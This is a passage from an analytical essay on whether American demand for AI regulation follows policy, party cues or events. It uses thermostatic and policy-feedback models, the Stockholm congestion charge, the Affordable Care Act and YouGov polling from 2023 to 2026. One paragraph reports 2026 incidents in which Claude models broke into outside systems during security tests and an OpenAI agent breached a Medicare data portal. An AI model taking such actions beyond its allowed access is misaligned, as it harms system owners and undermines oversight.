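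In the thermostatic equation, new rules lower demand because they close part of the gap between what people want and what they have. Feedback changes how much regulation people want, and the two effects can occur together. Suppose again that the public wants 60 units of regulation and has 40, so demand for more is 20. The table gives the result of adding 10 units for different strengths of feedback.

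| Effect of each new unit on the wanted level | Wanted level | Rules in force | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1.5 | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| Lowers it by 0.5 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| None (thermostat alone) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Raises it by 0.5 | 65 | 50 | 15 |
| Raises it by 1 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Raises it by 1.5 | 75 | 50 | 25 |

If each unit of policy moves the wanted level by *f* units and nothing else changes, then ΔR = −(1 − *f*)ΔP, so demand for additional rules falls after tightening whenever *f* is below 1. When *f* is 0.5, for example, a 10-unit tightening raises the level of regulation people want from 60 to 65 but lowers their demand for additional rules from 20 to 15. A poll on whether AI needs more regulation would then show a decline, even though a poll on the new rules themselves might well show that they are more popular than before they passed.

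Political scientists call feedback self-reinforcing when a policy builds support for keeping it, and self-undermining when it builds opposition. Some use a separate term, accelerating, for policies that make people want still more, as the smoking bans seem to have done. Only accelerating feedback, with *f* above 1, contradicts the thermostat's prediction about which way demand moves.

The negative coefficients on spending in Wlezien's work therefore do not rule out feedback, since we would expect them whether feedback was absent or just weak. Feedback may also be too slow to show up in year-to-year changes. For instance, part of the yearly upward drift in the amount of defence Americans wanted could be people getting used to what earlier budgets had bought. Wlezien's method could not detect this, and few others could, because most researchers have modelled influence in one direction at a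 time, as Breznau (2017) points out in *Positive Returns and Equilibrium*.

If people grow attached to the rules, loosening them could produce a bigger reaction than tightening did. Suppose *f* is 0.5 and the government later removes the 10 units it added. If people's standards slip back to where they were, demand returns to 20. But if people still want 65 units, demand rises to 25, higher than before the government added the 10 units.

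### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into the inner city in January 2006. Most residents had opposed the charge. The city's mayor had promised no road tolls before the 2002 election, but the small Green party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compiles six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

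| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial agreed, not yet begun | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Four months after the charge returned for good | 65% |
| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

The surveys had between 1,600 and about 3,000 respondents each. They covered slightly different areas, but this explains little of the rise in support, because Eliasson found support only about three points higher in the city than in the surrounding county. In September 2006, after the trial ended, Stockholm voted narrowly to keep the charge.

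Support for the charge rose whatever effect people thought it had on congestion, which is evidence against the usual explanation that drivers saw the benefits. Traffic into and out of the charged zone did fall by about 22%, and congestion by 30–50%. But if seeing these benefits had won drivers over, support would have risen mainly because more people came to believe that the charge worked. Eliasson tested this by grouping respondents by the effect they thought the charge had on congestion. Beliefs changed only a little when the trial began, and by 2010 and 2011 they had returned roughly to their 2004 level, yet support stayed high. Among people who saw "some benefits", support went from a low of 35% to a peak of 77%. Among those who thought the charge had no effect at all, the share of supporters more than tripled from its lowest point.

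Self-interest does not explain the change any better. Drivers who often paid the charge were always the most hostile group, but their support rose from 15% to 53%. The drop in 2005 was sharpest among people who did not expect to pay anything.

Eliasson considers several other causes without claiming to settle the matter. Feared problems such as overcrowded trains did not appear, which may have softened some opponents' views. People also tend to prefer whatever arrangement they have. Before the charge, a quicker journey seemed worth less than the fee, but afterwards the same people might have minded losing the quicker journey more than paying. The explanation he develops most is that few residents had a settled view of congestion pricing, so they judged it by their attitude to something familiar. Those who saw the charge as a tax would dislike it, while those who saw it as an environmental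 measure would probably approve. In a related survey, around 90% of people in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon agreed that government should spend much more on protecting nature, so a charge seen as environmental could draw on widespread goodwill.

Newspaper coverage also became more favourable. Before the trial, 39% of articles about the charge were negative and 3% were positive. Afterwards, 22% were negative and 42% were positive. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (Winslott Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, 2009) found that the shift in the press coincided with the shift in opinion, which makes it hard to separate the effect of living with the charge from the effect of reading about it. The political parties, which had promised to respect the referendum, also came to accept the charge. Support rose another 12 points between the 2006 and 2007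 surveys, after a centre-right government had taken up a policy its parties once opposed.

There was no control group, but comparisons with other cities help. The populations of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon were otherwise much alike, but Helsinki and Lyon had no congestion charge, and attitudes there around 2011 resembled those in Stockholm before its trial. That favours experience as the cause. Gothenburg then introduced its own charge, and after a year opinion there was still split 50/50, according to an article from KTH, Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology. Börjesson, a transport researcher quoted in the article, suggests that Gothenburg had less congestion to relieve and that politicians had sold its charge as a source of revenue. Experience of a rule therefore does not reliably produce a two-thirds majority for it. The problem the rule addresses and the way politicians present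 it probably matter a good deal.

### Laws that changed opinion little, or late

In 1996 the United States replaced open-ended cash aid for poor families with time-limited aid tied to work. Some Democrats hoped that voters would become more generous towards the poor once the programme they resented was gone. Soss and Schram (2006), in *A Public Transformed?*, found that welfare became less salient as an issue, but that the reform did little to change the public's willingness to help, even though it was a huge change in policy that politicians had talked about for years.

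Soss and Schram, as Larsen describes their argument, explain this by placing policies on a scale of proximity, from those people experience directly to those they know only through acquaintances or the news. They expect the closer ones to have more effect. Policies also differ in how visible they are. Welfare reform was highly visible but distant from most voters, who had never claimed welfare and so had no experience of their own to check their existing beliefs against.

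The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that President Obama signed in 2010, affected people's lives more directly, but party loyalty limited how much it changed their views. In the law's early years, many beneficiaries credited it with improving their access to care but still judged it overall according to their party and their trust in government. Mettler and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults in 2010, including an extra 200 people from low-income households, and interviewed the same people again every two years until 2018. Respondents rated the law from 1 (strongly unfavourable) to 9 (strongly favourable).

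The final interviews came after Republicans had taken control of Congress and the presidency and tried to repeal the law, failing in the Senate by one vote. Support rose, especially among the groups where it had been lowest. The predicted rating among strong Republicans went from about 3 in the earlier years to about 4 in 2018, while the rating among strong Democrats, at around 6, changed less. People with incomes under $35,000 became much more favourable, while richer people's views hardly changed. Those who said the law had done nothing for them came to rate it about as highly as those who said it had helped them a great deal. The researchers think the threat of repeal made people notice benefits they had taken for granted, and that people disliked the prospect of losing those benefits more than they had liked gaining them.

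That fits feedback theory, though it might also be a thermostatic response, since a public that expects the government to cut back health policy should become more supportive of it. The wording of the question favours the feedback account, because it asked about the law itself and so measured something close to an absolute preference. A strong Republican who moved from 3 to 4 had come to dislike an existing law less, which is different from asking for more health regulation.

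However, the study measures the threat simply as the year 2018, so anything else that changed after 2016 would count as part of the threat. For example, Congress had by then ended the individual mandate, which penalised people for going without insurance. Some people may have liked the law better without one of its most visible costs.

The Stockholm and smoking-ban examples may also make this effect look stronger than it usually is, because researchers tend to write about policies that seem to have changed minds. Larsen gathered 65 published studies containing 578 estimates of how policies affected individuals' attitudes or political behaviour. More than half of the estimates he could test were too weak to distinguish from chance. He could put 94 of the estimates on a common scale, and their average was 0.13, meaning that a one-standard-deviation change in a policy went with a 0.13-standard-deviation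 change in the outcome. With only one policy and one outcome, the policy would account for less than 2% of the differences between people. Where studies did find an effect on attitudes to social policy, the policy more often reinforced its own support than undermined it. Effects on political participation were larger than those on general political attitudes.

He found no sign that policies people experienced personally had larger effects than distant ones. This is only weak evidence against the proximity condition, because few of the studies measured how people's experience changed over time. His review also cannot settle whether feedback is stronger than the thermostatic response, because it included only studies of individuals. It left out studies using national averages, such as Soroka and Wlezien's, which provide most of the evidence for the thermostatic response.

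### People who choose the policies they like

Most of the studies Larsen reviewed compared people at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy increased its own support or was adopted where support was already high. For example, a state where more people dislike smoke will ban smoking sooner. Comparisons between individuals have the same problem. Republicans were less likely than others to sign up for insurance under the Affordable Care Act, so a survey comparing people who enrolled with people who did not would pick up differences in opinion that existed before anyone enrolled.

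Interviewing the same people before and after a law takes effect removes much of the problem, because each person's earlier answer serves as a baseline. It is also better than asking people whether they have changed their minds. In Stockholm in 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more positive about the congestion charge that year, but a year later only 13% remembered doing so. Still, repeated interviews cannot separate the effect of a law from the effects of other events between interviews.

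To separate a law's effect from a wider shift in opinion, researchers need to compare people the law covered with people it did not. Pacheco compares states that had smoking bans with states that did not, since a national trend against smoking would have affected both. States may still have acted when local opinion was already turning, but analysts can check this by looking at opinion in the years before each ban. This objection is weaker for Stockholm's congestion charge, because politicians imposed it on a public that opposed it. Using a lottery to decide who comes under a policy first would give the clearest evidence, but governments seldom agree to that.

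Researchers could combine two of these methods to study American AI laws. A pollster could interview people in New York, Illinois and several states without such laws in December 2026, just before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, then interview the same people a year or two later and compare how opinion changed in states with and without the laws. Neither state adopted its law at random, and both lean Democratic, so the comparison would have to allow for party.

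### Which AI rules people would notice

Some AI rules would be much more visible to ordinary people than others. The expectations below are inferred from the studies of other policies, and they assume that visibility and proximity matter, which the evidence only partly supports.

| Kind of AI rule | What most people would notice | Expected effect on support for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on chatbots and AI-made images | The label, often | A modest gain, as people come to expect it |
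| A right to have a human review an automated decision | Little, until a machine turns them down | A gain among those it helps; a loss if the review is slow or empty |
| A ban or age limit on a popular AI product | The loss of the product | A loss before and just after it starts, with recovery possible |
| Liability for harm to children | Court cases in the news | A gain if families win cases that seem deserved |
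| Safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers | Almost nothing | No trace |
| Independent audits of frontier developers | Almost nothing | No trace, unless an audited model causes serious harm |

A label doesn't burden its readers and may slowly change what they regard as decent behaviour, much as the smoking bans did. After a few years, people might see an unlabelled chatbot that passed for a person as a kind of fraud. They might equally stop noticing the label, as they do with most warnings, and Vermont's short-lived requirement to label genetically modified food is probably a closer precedent than the smoking bans. A right to human review would affect fewer people but matter more to each of them. Someone who gets a job interview because a person overruled the software knows that the right helped them.

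Bans and age limits on popular products most resemble Stockholm's charge, because they burden the public directly and immediately. If they follow the same course, support will be lowest just before they begin, when people have heard the warnings but not yet experienced the results. Polls from those months would be a poor guide to later opinion. A long gap between passing a rule and applying it extends this period. The European Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would lengthen it for rules on software that screens job applicants.

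The public is unlikely to notice safety rules for frontier developers. The rules are meant to prevent accidents, and people can't feel grateful for an accident that never happened. Most Californians will never read a safety framework or learn that a company filed an incident report. If feedback depends on people noticing a rule, California's SB 53 should barely change general opinion, however well or badly it works.

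If a model that had passed its audit caused a disaster, millions of people would hear of the audit law for the first time, and they would hear of it because it had failed. Some would conclude that such rules are useless and want less regulation, while others would conclude that the rules were far too weak and want more. The feedback studies don't indicate which reaction would prevail.

These laws could change the politics around them even if they had no effect on the general public. Their costs fall on a handful of rich companies that can organise well, and policies of that kind are the most likely to attract powerful opponents. But Illinois's law will also create work for auditing firms, which would have a commercial interest in keeping it. These effects would appear in lobbying and campaign money long before they appeared in polls.

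The Affordable Care Act also suggests that a threat to repeal a law could make it popular. Federal attempts to override state AI laws are a similar threat, and they have given California's SB 53 more publicity than its reporting rules could. But Americans who rallied to the health law stood to lose insurance and medical care. Few Californians could name anything they would lose if SB 53 were overridden, so a campaign to defend it would have to rely on general worries about AI. A state law that protected children from chatbots, or gave workers the right to appeal decisions made by software, would be much easier to defend.

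Rules can also be slow to change opinion. In Pacheco's study, people wanted further smoking restrictions only after living with the bans for a long time. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months.

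## The view that events and parties move opinion more than policy does

The thermostatic model works only if people hear which way AI policy is moving, and policy feedback depends mostly on people noticing the rules they live under. A third view holds that AI rules are too obscure for either, and that opinion instead follows visible events, such as layoffs, accidents and data centres going up nearby, and what the politicians people trust say about AI. If people never hear of a new law, any movement in the polls after it passes must come from a change in the level of regulation they want.

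### What people know about AI policy

By spring 2026, Congress had twice failed to block state AI laws and President Trump had signed an order against them. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% were not sure. Only 11% were unsure whether AI in general should be more or less regulated. At least 19% therefore had a view on how much AI should be regulated but not on the main federal proposal to change that.

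Someone who knows the arguments well may still be unsure, so being unsure doesn't show that a person is uninformed. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 47 countries with the University of Melbourne, measured awareness directly and found that 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. In the United States, awareness was 11%, although 72% of Americans thought regulation was necessary, according to KPMG's American summary, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

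Americans who knew of no national AI law were nearly right, because Congress had not passed a general one, but Czechs who gave the same answer were overlooking the EU's AI Act, which had become law in August 2024. Awareness of AI laws may have grown since, as American states have passed more of them. Still, in early 2026, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI itself, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

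A single poll could easily miss even a strong thermostatic reaction if few people hear about the law. Suppose 11% of Americans hear about a new AI law, all of them wanted more regulation beforehand, and a third of them now think there is enough. Net support would fall by less than four points, about the same as the 3.8-point margin of error in YouGov's survey.

KPMG's figures offer a hint that knowledge of the rules affects opinion. Among advanced economies, awareness was highest in Norway, Estonia, Latvia, Singapore and Switzerland. In all five, the share of people who considered current safeguards adequate was well above the advanced-economy average of 37%. Awareness was also high in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where majorities said there was already too much AI regulation. The thermostatic model of opinion would predict this pattern, but enthusiasm for AI could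 also produce it, because people in emerging economies expect more benefit from AI and might want fewer rules regardless of what they knew about the law.

### Whether the news makes up for what people don't know

Soroka and Wlezien answer the charge of public ignorance in *Information and Democracy* (2022). They argue that citizens need only a rough signal of whether policy is going up or down, not knowledge of what a law contains or what a programme costs, and that news coverage can provide that signal. They base this on the link they found between American budgets, news coverage and opinion.

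A reporter can easily write that Congress raised or cut a budget, and a reader can remember which. AI policy is much harder to summarise. In June and July 2026, Americans could read about Trump's voluntary oversight order, a bipartisan draft to block state AI laws, and compulsory audits in Illinois. A reader who judged whether each story meant more or less regulation might still have ended the summer with no clear idea of the overall direction.

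The signal might therefore be too muddled to move opinion even if everyone followed the news. Researchers could check this by counting news sentences about AI rules becoming tighter or looser, as Soroka and Wlezien did for spending, and testing whether net support for regulation later moves in the opposite direction. If it does, low awareness of particular statutes is a weak objection to the thermostatic model, because people can get the impression that the government is cracking down on AI without being able to name one law.

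### The implied thermostat

An even simpler shortcut is to go by the president's party. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* proposes an "implied thermostatic model", in which people assume that government is growing under a Democratic president and shrinking under a Republican, and adjust their demands accordingly, without needing any information about laws or budgets.

*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier draft by Coggins, Stimson and the same two colleagues, illustrates the shortcut with the Affordable Care Act. The law's central feature, the requirement to buy insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan resembled one Republican Mitt Romney had put forward in Massachusetts. The public still saw it as decisively liberal, because President Obama proposed it and Democrats supplied almost all the votes.

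In their simple example, a third of voters want more government than Democrats provide, a third want less than Republicans provide, and the rest want something in between. Under a Democratic president, only the first third asks government to do more. When a Republican takes over, the voters in between join them, and the share asking for more jumps from 33% to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind about how much government they want. In practice the movement is smaller and slower, because some people think policy is about right and presidents change policy gradually.

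In this model, a change in the president's party would move opinion much less on AI. Suppose 60% of Americans want stricter AI rules than either party would adopt, 20% want something between the parties' positions, and 20% want less than either. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president would raise the share wanting more regulation from 60% to 80%. A change back would lower it only to 60%, so a clear majority would still want more. The president's party matters less as more people want stricter rules than either party offers.

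Coggins and colleagues also limit the theory to issues on which the parties regularly take opposite sides, and AI only partly meets that condition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump had. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the largest share for any of the eight. 73% of Democrats thought Harris would have done better, compared with 8% of Republicans. This 65-point gap between the parties was the narrowest in the survey, but it still suggests that many people are already willing to judge AI policy by who is in charge.

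The shortcut can also mislead. Trump's June 2026 order tightened oversight, though only through a voluntary scheme. A voter who judged by the president's party would assume he was loosening the rules. The predictions of the ordinary and implied thermostats would differ more sharply if the new Democratic Congress passed a strict AI law in 2027 and Trump signed it. People who followed the news should then want less additional regulation, while those who considered only the president's party should want as much as before.

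### A test on confidence in government

Pew Research Center has asked Americans how confident they are that the government will regulate AI effectively, once under President Biden and once under Trump. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the shares with little or no confidence in the government to do this, and in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

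| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Government to regulate AI | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies to use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The reversal fits one premise of the implied thermostat, that people judge AI policy partly by who holds power, but it fits the rest of the theory much less well. Most Republicans want more AI regulation, so if they had inferred from Trump's presidency that rules were getting weaker, they should have become less confident that the government would regulate AI effectively. Instead they became more confident, which looks like trust in their own side. The Democrats' 20-point loss of confidence could come from an inference about policy, distrust of Trump, or both.

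Confidence in government is also different from demand for rules. A Republican in 2024 might have lacked confidence because they expected Biden's officials to regulate badly or too much, while a Democrat in 2026 might lack it because they expect Trump's officials to do too little. Both would give Pew the same answer but want opposite things, so the confidence figures don't show whether net support for regulation rose, fell or stayed the same.

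Views of companies moved in the same directions, though less far, which suggests that people were not only judging regulators. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in an Axios and Harris poll of company reputations, the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 but have since split, with Democrats turning sharply against them. Some Democrats may have come to see the industry as an ally of the president.

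### Following party leaders

Under the implied thermostat, a president who opposes AI rules makes the public as a whole want more of them. If voters instead follow party cues, the president's supporters come to want fewer rules, while his opponents may want more because he is against them, so opinion in the two parties moves apart.

*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on immigration, traces the idea to the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that elites in government and the media shape the public's political views. Cues from elites are more likely to sway people when an issue is complex or when people know little about it. Both conditions hold for AI regulation, so the public's lack of knowledge, which weakens the thermostat, ought to give party leaders more influence over opinion.

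Experiments can isolate the effect of a cue by randomly assigning who receives it. Ma and Miles (2025) told respondents about an invented American trade agreement and varied which party supported or opposed it. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Few people hold firm views on a trade agreement they have just heard of, and the same is probably true of a bill on audits for frontier developers. But people have strong feelings about AI in general and hear about it constantly. A cue may therefore change opinion on a particular bill more than it changes the wish for more regulation.

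The direct evidence on AI is observational. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Germans and Americans on four ways of moderating AI output, including for safety and to reduce bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were the most favourable to all four, which matches what those parties' politicians say. But people also choose parties that share their values, so the match would exist even if politicians had no influence on voters' views of AI.

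### Whether demand for AI rules has split by party

Until recently, party leaders gave few clear cues on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022 and surveyed 129 state legislators. They found broad support in both parties, which they attribute to the issue being so new that it had no established coalitions and no obvious place in existing party disputes. Supporters could present a bill as a matter of insurance pricing, for example, and avoid subjects the parties were already fighting over.

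Jacobson and colleagues describe four ways such an issue can become partisan. Politicians may define the problem in terms associated with one party, such as racial bias in policing. They may propose a tool that one party dislikes on principle, such as a new regulator. Groups tied to one party may take up the cause, or the issue may end up in a field where the parties already disagree. Jacobson and colleagues think several of these have been happening since 2022, as lobbying has become better coordinated and proposals tougher. However, only about 2% of the legislators they invited took part, and legislators may divide long before voters do.

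In 2025, voters had mostly not divided along party lines over AI regulation. After the White House published a plan opposing AI regulation that summer, majorities of both parties favoured all five of the regulatory proposals before Congress that they were asked about, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that researchers had expected a party divide over whether government should strictly regulate AI, but found Republicans and Democrats in agreement, with 58% of all Americans in favour.

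The most recent surveys include one from October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| YouGov, March–April | AI should be more regulated | 83% | 70% | 77% |
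| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |

In all three surveys, a majority of every group wants more regulation, so the parties have not split over the direction of change. The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from 6 to 24 points, and differences in wording may explain most of that range. The gap is widest on the question about the government's record, which encourages people to rate Trump. The increase from 6 points in YouGov's survey to 13 in Navigator's is not evidence of a trend, because the two organisations ask different questions of different samples.

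The parties differ much more on federal preemption, where Trump has taken a clear side. In the YouGov survey, Republicans supported blocking state AI laws by 43% to 28%, and Democrats opposed it by 50% to 21%. Many Republicans must therefore want both more AI regulation and a block on state AI laws. They may prefer one national law. But we would also expect this pattern if party cues shape views of particular policies without changing general support for regulation.

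Trump gave a much stronger cue in September 2026. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*) and dismissed criticism of the technology as a "hoax" (Leubsdorf, 2026, *Trump's adamant AI stance*). A few weeks later, 61% of Republicans in Navigator's survey still wanted more regulation. Without a Navigator figure for Republicans from just before his remarks, it is unclear whether they had any effect, but they did not turn most of his party against regulation.

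Data centres are a harder test because Trump has promoted them insistently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area. By September, Roytburg reports, an Annenberg poll found 61% opposed, and 54% of Republicans. If Republicans had been following the president, their opposition should have been low.

They may not have followed Trump partly because other Republicans were telling them the opposite. Trump was at odds with many of his party's candidates, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Cupp, in *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*, points out that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, welcomed a $40 billion investment by Google and then paused approvals for about 1,800 data centre projects. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania,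 made a similar turn. Both governors appear to have been following the voters, so if voters and leaders later agree, that alone will not show who moved first.

### Alarm, jobs and the attention cycle

Events can make people want more regulation without any help from politicians. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, found that people who see AI as more risky and uncertain are more supportive of rules that put safety first. It compares AI with nuclear energy, where high-profile events have strongly affected what people want from regulators. The finding is a correlation, however, and a general dislike of AI could make people both perceive more risk and want more rules.

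*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on environmental politics by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how such alarm tends to rise and fade, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts worry about a problem before most people have heard of it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. As they learn what they would have to give up for a solution, some lose heart, others get bored, and attention drifts to a newer problem. The agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of concern usually survive, though, and interest flares up again from time to time, so the issue never quite disappears.

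AI was well into the rising part of the cycle in 2026. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, and the share who chose AI tripled in ten months.

| Navigator survey | AI among top five priorities |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

AI still came far behind inflation, at 61%, and jobs and the economy, at 44%. Demand for regulation rose much less than attention, with the share wanting more going from 60% in the December survey to 66% in the October one. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% of likely voters said in September that government needs to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, a change within the margin of error. Pew found in February that 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and in an October poll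 for the Associated Press, 64% said it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People seem to have cared more about an opinion that most of them already held.

If attention to AI and demand for regulation can rise separately, one can also fall without the other. Pollsters ask everyone about regulation, including people who have stopped thinking about AI, and someone who loses interest may keep answering "more" for years. The end of an attention cycle therefore does not by itself mean that opinion has swung back. Net support is more likely to fall during the stage when people learn about the drawbacks of regulation, for instance if a popular product disappears or companies blame new rules for higher prices.

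Coggins and colleagues expect some events to change opinion permanently. They argue that when a war, a depression or a social movement changes how much of a policy people want, a change of government does not reverse the shift, because government did not cause it. An AI disaster could have that effect, but a run of minor incidents seems more likely to follow Downs's pattern.

Fear for jobs might last longer than alarm about incidents. Downs thought attention faded partly because most people did not suffer from the problem themselves. In YouGov's survey, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, including 72% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Among people with jobs, 36% were concerned that they would lose their own job, hours or pay to AI. If those losses happen, people will keep thinking about the issue whatever the news is covering. But they may not demand AI regulation.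 Someone who loses a job to software might want unemployment pay, retraining or a tax on the companies that gained, and care little about safety audits.

### Incidents in 2026 and the problem of timing

The jump in attention came during a series of disclosures about AI misbehaviour. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

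Navigator's polls don't establish that the incidents drove the rise. Safety and security topped the list of AI concerns in its October survey, with 44% naming them among their two greatest, but the same weeks also brought an election campaign, fights over data centres, Trump's posts and a former AI executive's warning that AI could end civilisation within a decade. Navigator also has no published reading between December and August, so the first four points of the rise could have come in January, long before Anthropic disclosed anything.

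Earlier events had already soured opinion. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) described a backlash in May over jobs and electricity bills, with 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats saying AI was moving too fast. Opinion may also influence events. Once voters care about AI, journalists have more reason to investigate accidents and politicians to talk about them. The later coverage can then look like the cause of concern that preceded it.

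Daily surveys could help distinguish between some of these explanations. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) has asked 11 Americans every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. Support rose until about 18 April 2025 and then declined. The standard error on that date is 19 days, so the turning point probably fell between mid-March and late May. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January, so a delayed reaction to that decision might explain the turn, but an immediate one would not. Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, just after Trump won the election and before he had changed any policy, which is some evidence that party influences opinion.

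Jones measures support for developing AI, not demand for rules, and he calls his analysis of the turning point speculative. His online panel is also not perfectly representative. Someone could still use his method to ask people each day whether AI needs more or less regulation, then compare the answers just before and after an event. With 11 respondents a day for two weeks on either side, the share wanting more regulation would have to shift by about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 50 a day, it would have to shift by about 5 points, and the survey would cost around $20 a day at the rate Jones pays.

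Analysts would need to list the events in advance, because otherwise they could find something to explain every bump in the polls. They should prefer unexpected events, since opinion may move ahead of a scheduled vote. Running the same survey in a country where the event got little coverage would also help. If demand for regulation repeatedly jumped within days of an unexpected disclosure but stayed flat around the signing of a major AI law, that would be good evidence that events matter more than policy, at least in the short run.

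### Where the three views disagree

The thermostat, policy feedback and the view that events and parties dominate fit into one equation:

ΔR = E − (*k* − *f*)ΔP

ΔR is the change in demand for more regulation, and ΔP is the change in the rules. E is any change in the amount of regulation people want that the rules did not cause, *k* is the share of the policy change that people notice, and *f* is how much each new unit of regulation changes the amount they want. Suppose a government adds 10 units of regulation in a year when an accident raises the amount people want by 5, and *f* is 0.1. Demand for more regulation falls by 4 if people notice the whole policy change, but rises by 4 if they notice only a fifth of it. The three views differ on how large these quantities are.

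**Do people register policy?** The thermostat works only if *k* is well above zero, whether people learn about policy from the news or guess it from the president's party. KPMG's awareness figures suggest that *k* is small for AI statutes. It could be much larger for a law that dominates the news for weeks, but no AI law has yet done that in the United States.

The level of regulation the public wants can move on its own under all three views, but only under the third would E outweigh everything else. Growing fear of AI would keep E positive and could hide a thermostatic response for years. The best time to look for that response would be a calm period in which governments kept adding rules.

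According to feedback theory, experience of the rules can change what people want, in either direction. People don't need to know that a law exists for this to happen, since they can get used to labels on chatbots without learning who required them. So *f* could be substantial even where *k* is close to zero. In that case, tightening the rules would raise demand for more regulation if people liked living under them, and lower it if they didn't.

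## Has demand for AI rules followed policy since 2023?

Between February 2023 and March 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans four times whether the AI industry should be more regulated, less regulated or see no change. The answers offer a first test of whether opinion follows policy, because Washington tightened its AI rules under President Biden and then loosened them under President Trump. If people responded to policy like a thermostat and the level of regulation they wanted stayed the same, net support for more regulation should have fallen under Biden and risen under Trump, but it rose under both.

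### The YouGov series

YouGov included AI in a list of 40 or more industries and asked each respondent about half of them or slightly fewer, chosen at random. The first three rows below come from YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2023), *Regulation of Industries* (2024) and *Industry regulation* (2025), and the last comes from its March 2026 survey.

| Survey | Number asked about AI | More regulated | Less regulated | Net support | Margin of error on net support |
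|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 874 | 58% | 10% | +48 | ±5 |
| September 2024 | 1,124 | 72% | 5% | +67 | ±4 |
| August 2025 | 512 | 71% | 7% | +64 | ±7 |
| March 2026 | 683 | 79% | 5% | +74 | ±6 |

These margins are wider than the ones YouGov publishes, which apply to a percentage of the whole sample. They come from the standard formula for the difference between two shares in one survey:

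margin = 1.96 × √( D × [m + l − (m − l)²] / n )

Here m is the share wanting more regulation, l is the share wanting less, and n is the number of people who answered. D adjusts for weighting, which makes a poll less precise than its sample size suggests because some respondents count more than others. YouGov's description of its weights implies a D of about 1.2 in 2023, 1.7 in 2024 and 2.0 in August 2025. The March 2026 margin uses the August 2025 value, on the assumption that the weights were equally uneven.

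A change between two surveys is subject to the error in both. The first rise, of 19 points, has a margin of error of about 6.5 and is clearly real. The 3-point dip that followed has a margin of nearly 9, so opinion may not have moved at all. Net support then rose by 10 points, just over its margin of 9.4. From September 2024 to March 2026, it rose by 7 points, just short of its margin of 7.2. The share wanting more regulation also rose by 7 points over those eighteen months. That increase exceeds its margin of 5.5, which is smaller because it applies to a single share rather than the difference between two. Demand probably grew after Trump took office, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

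### The rise while Washington was tightening

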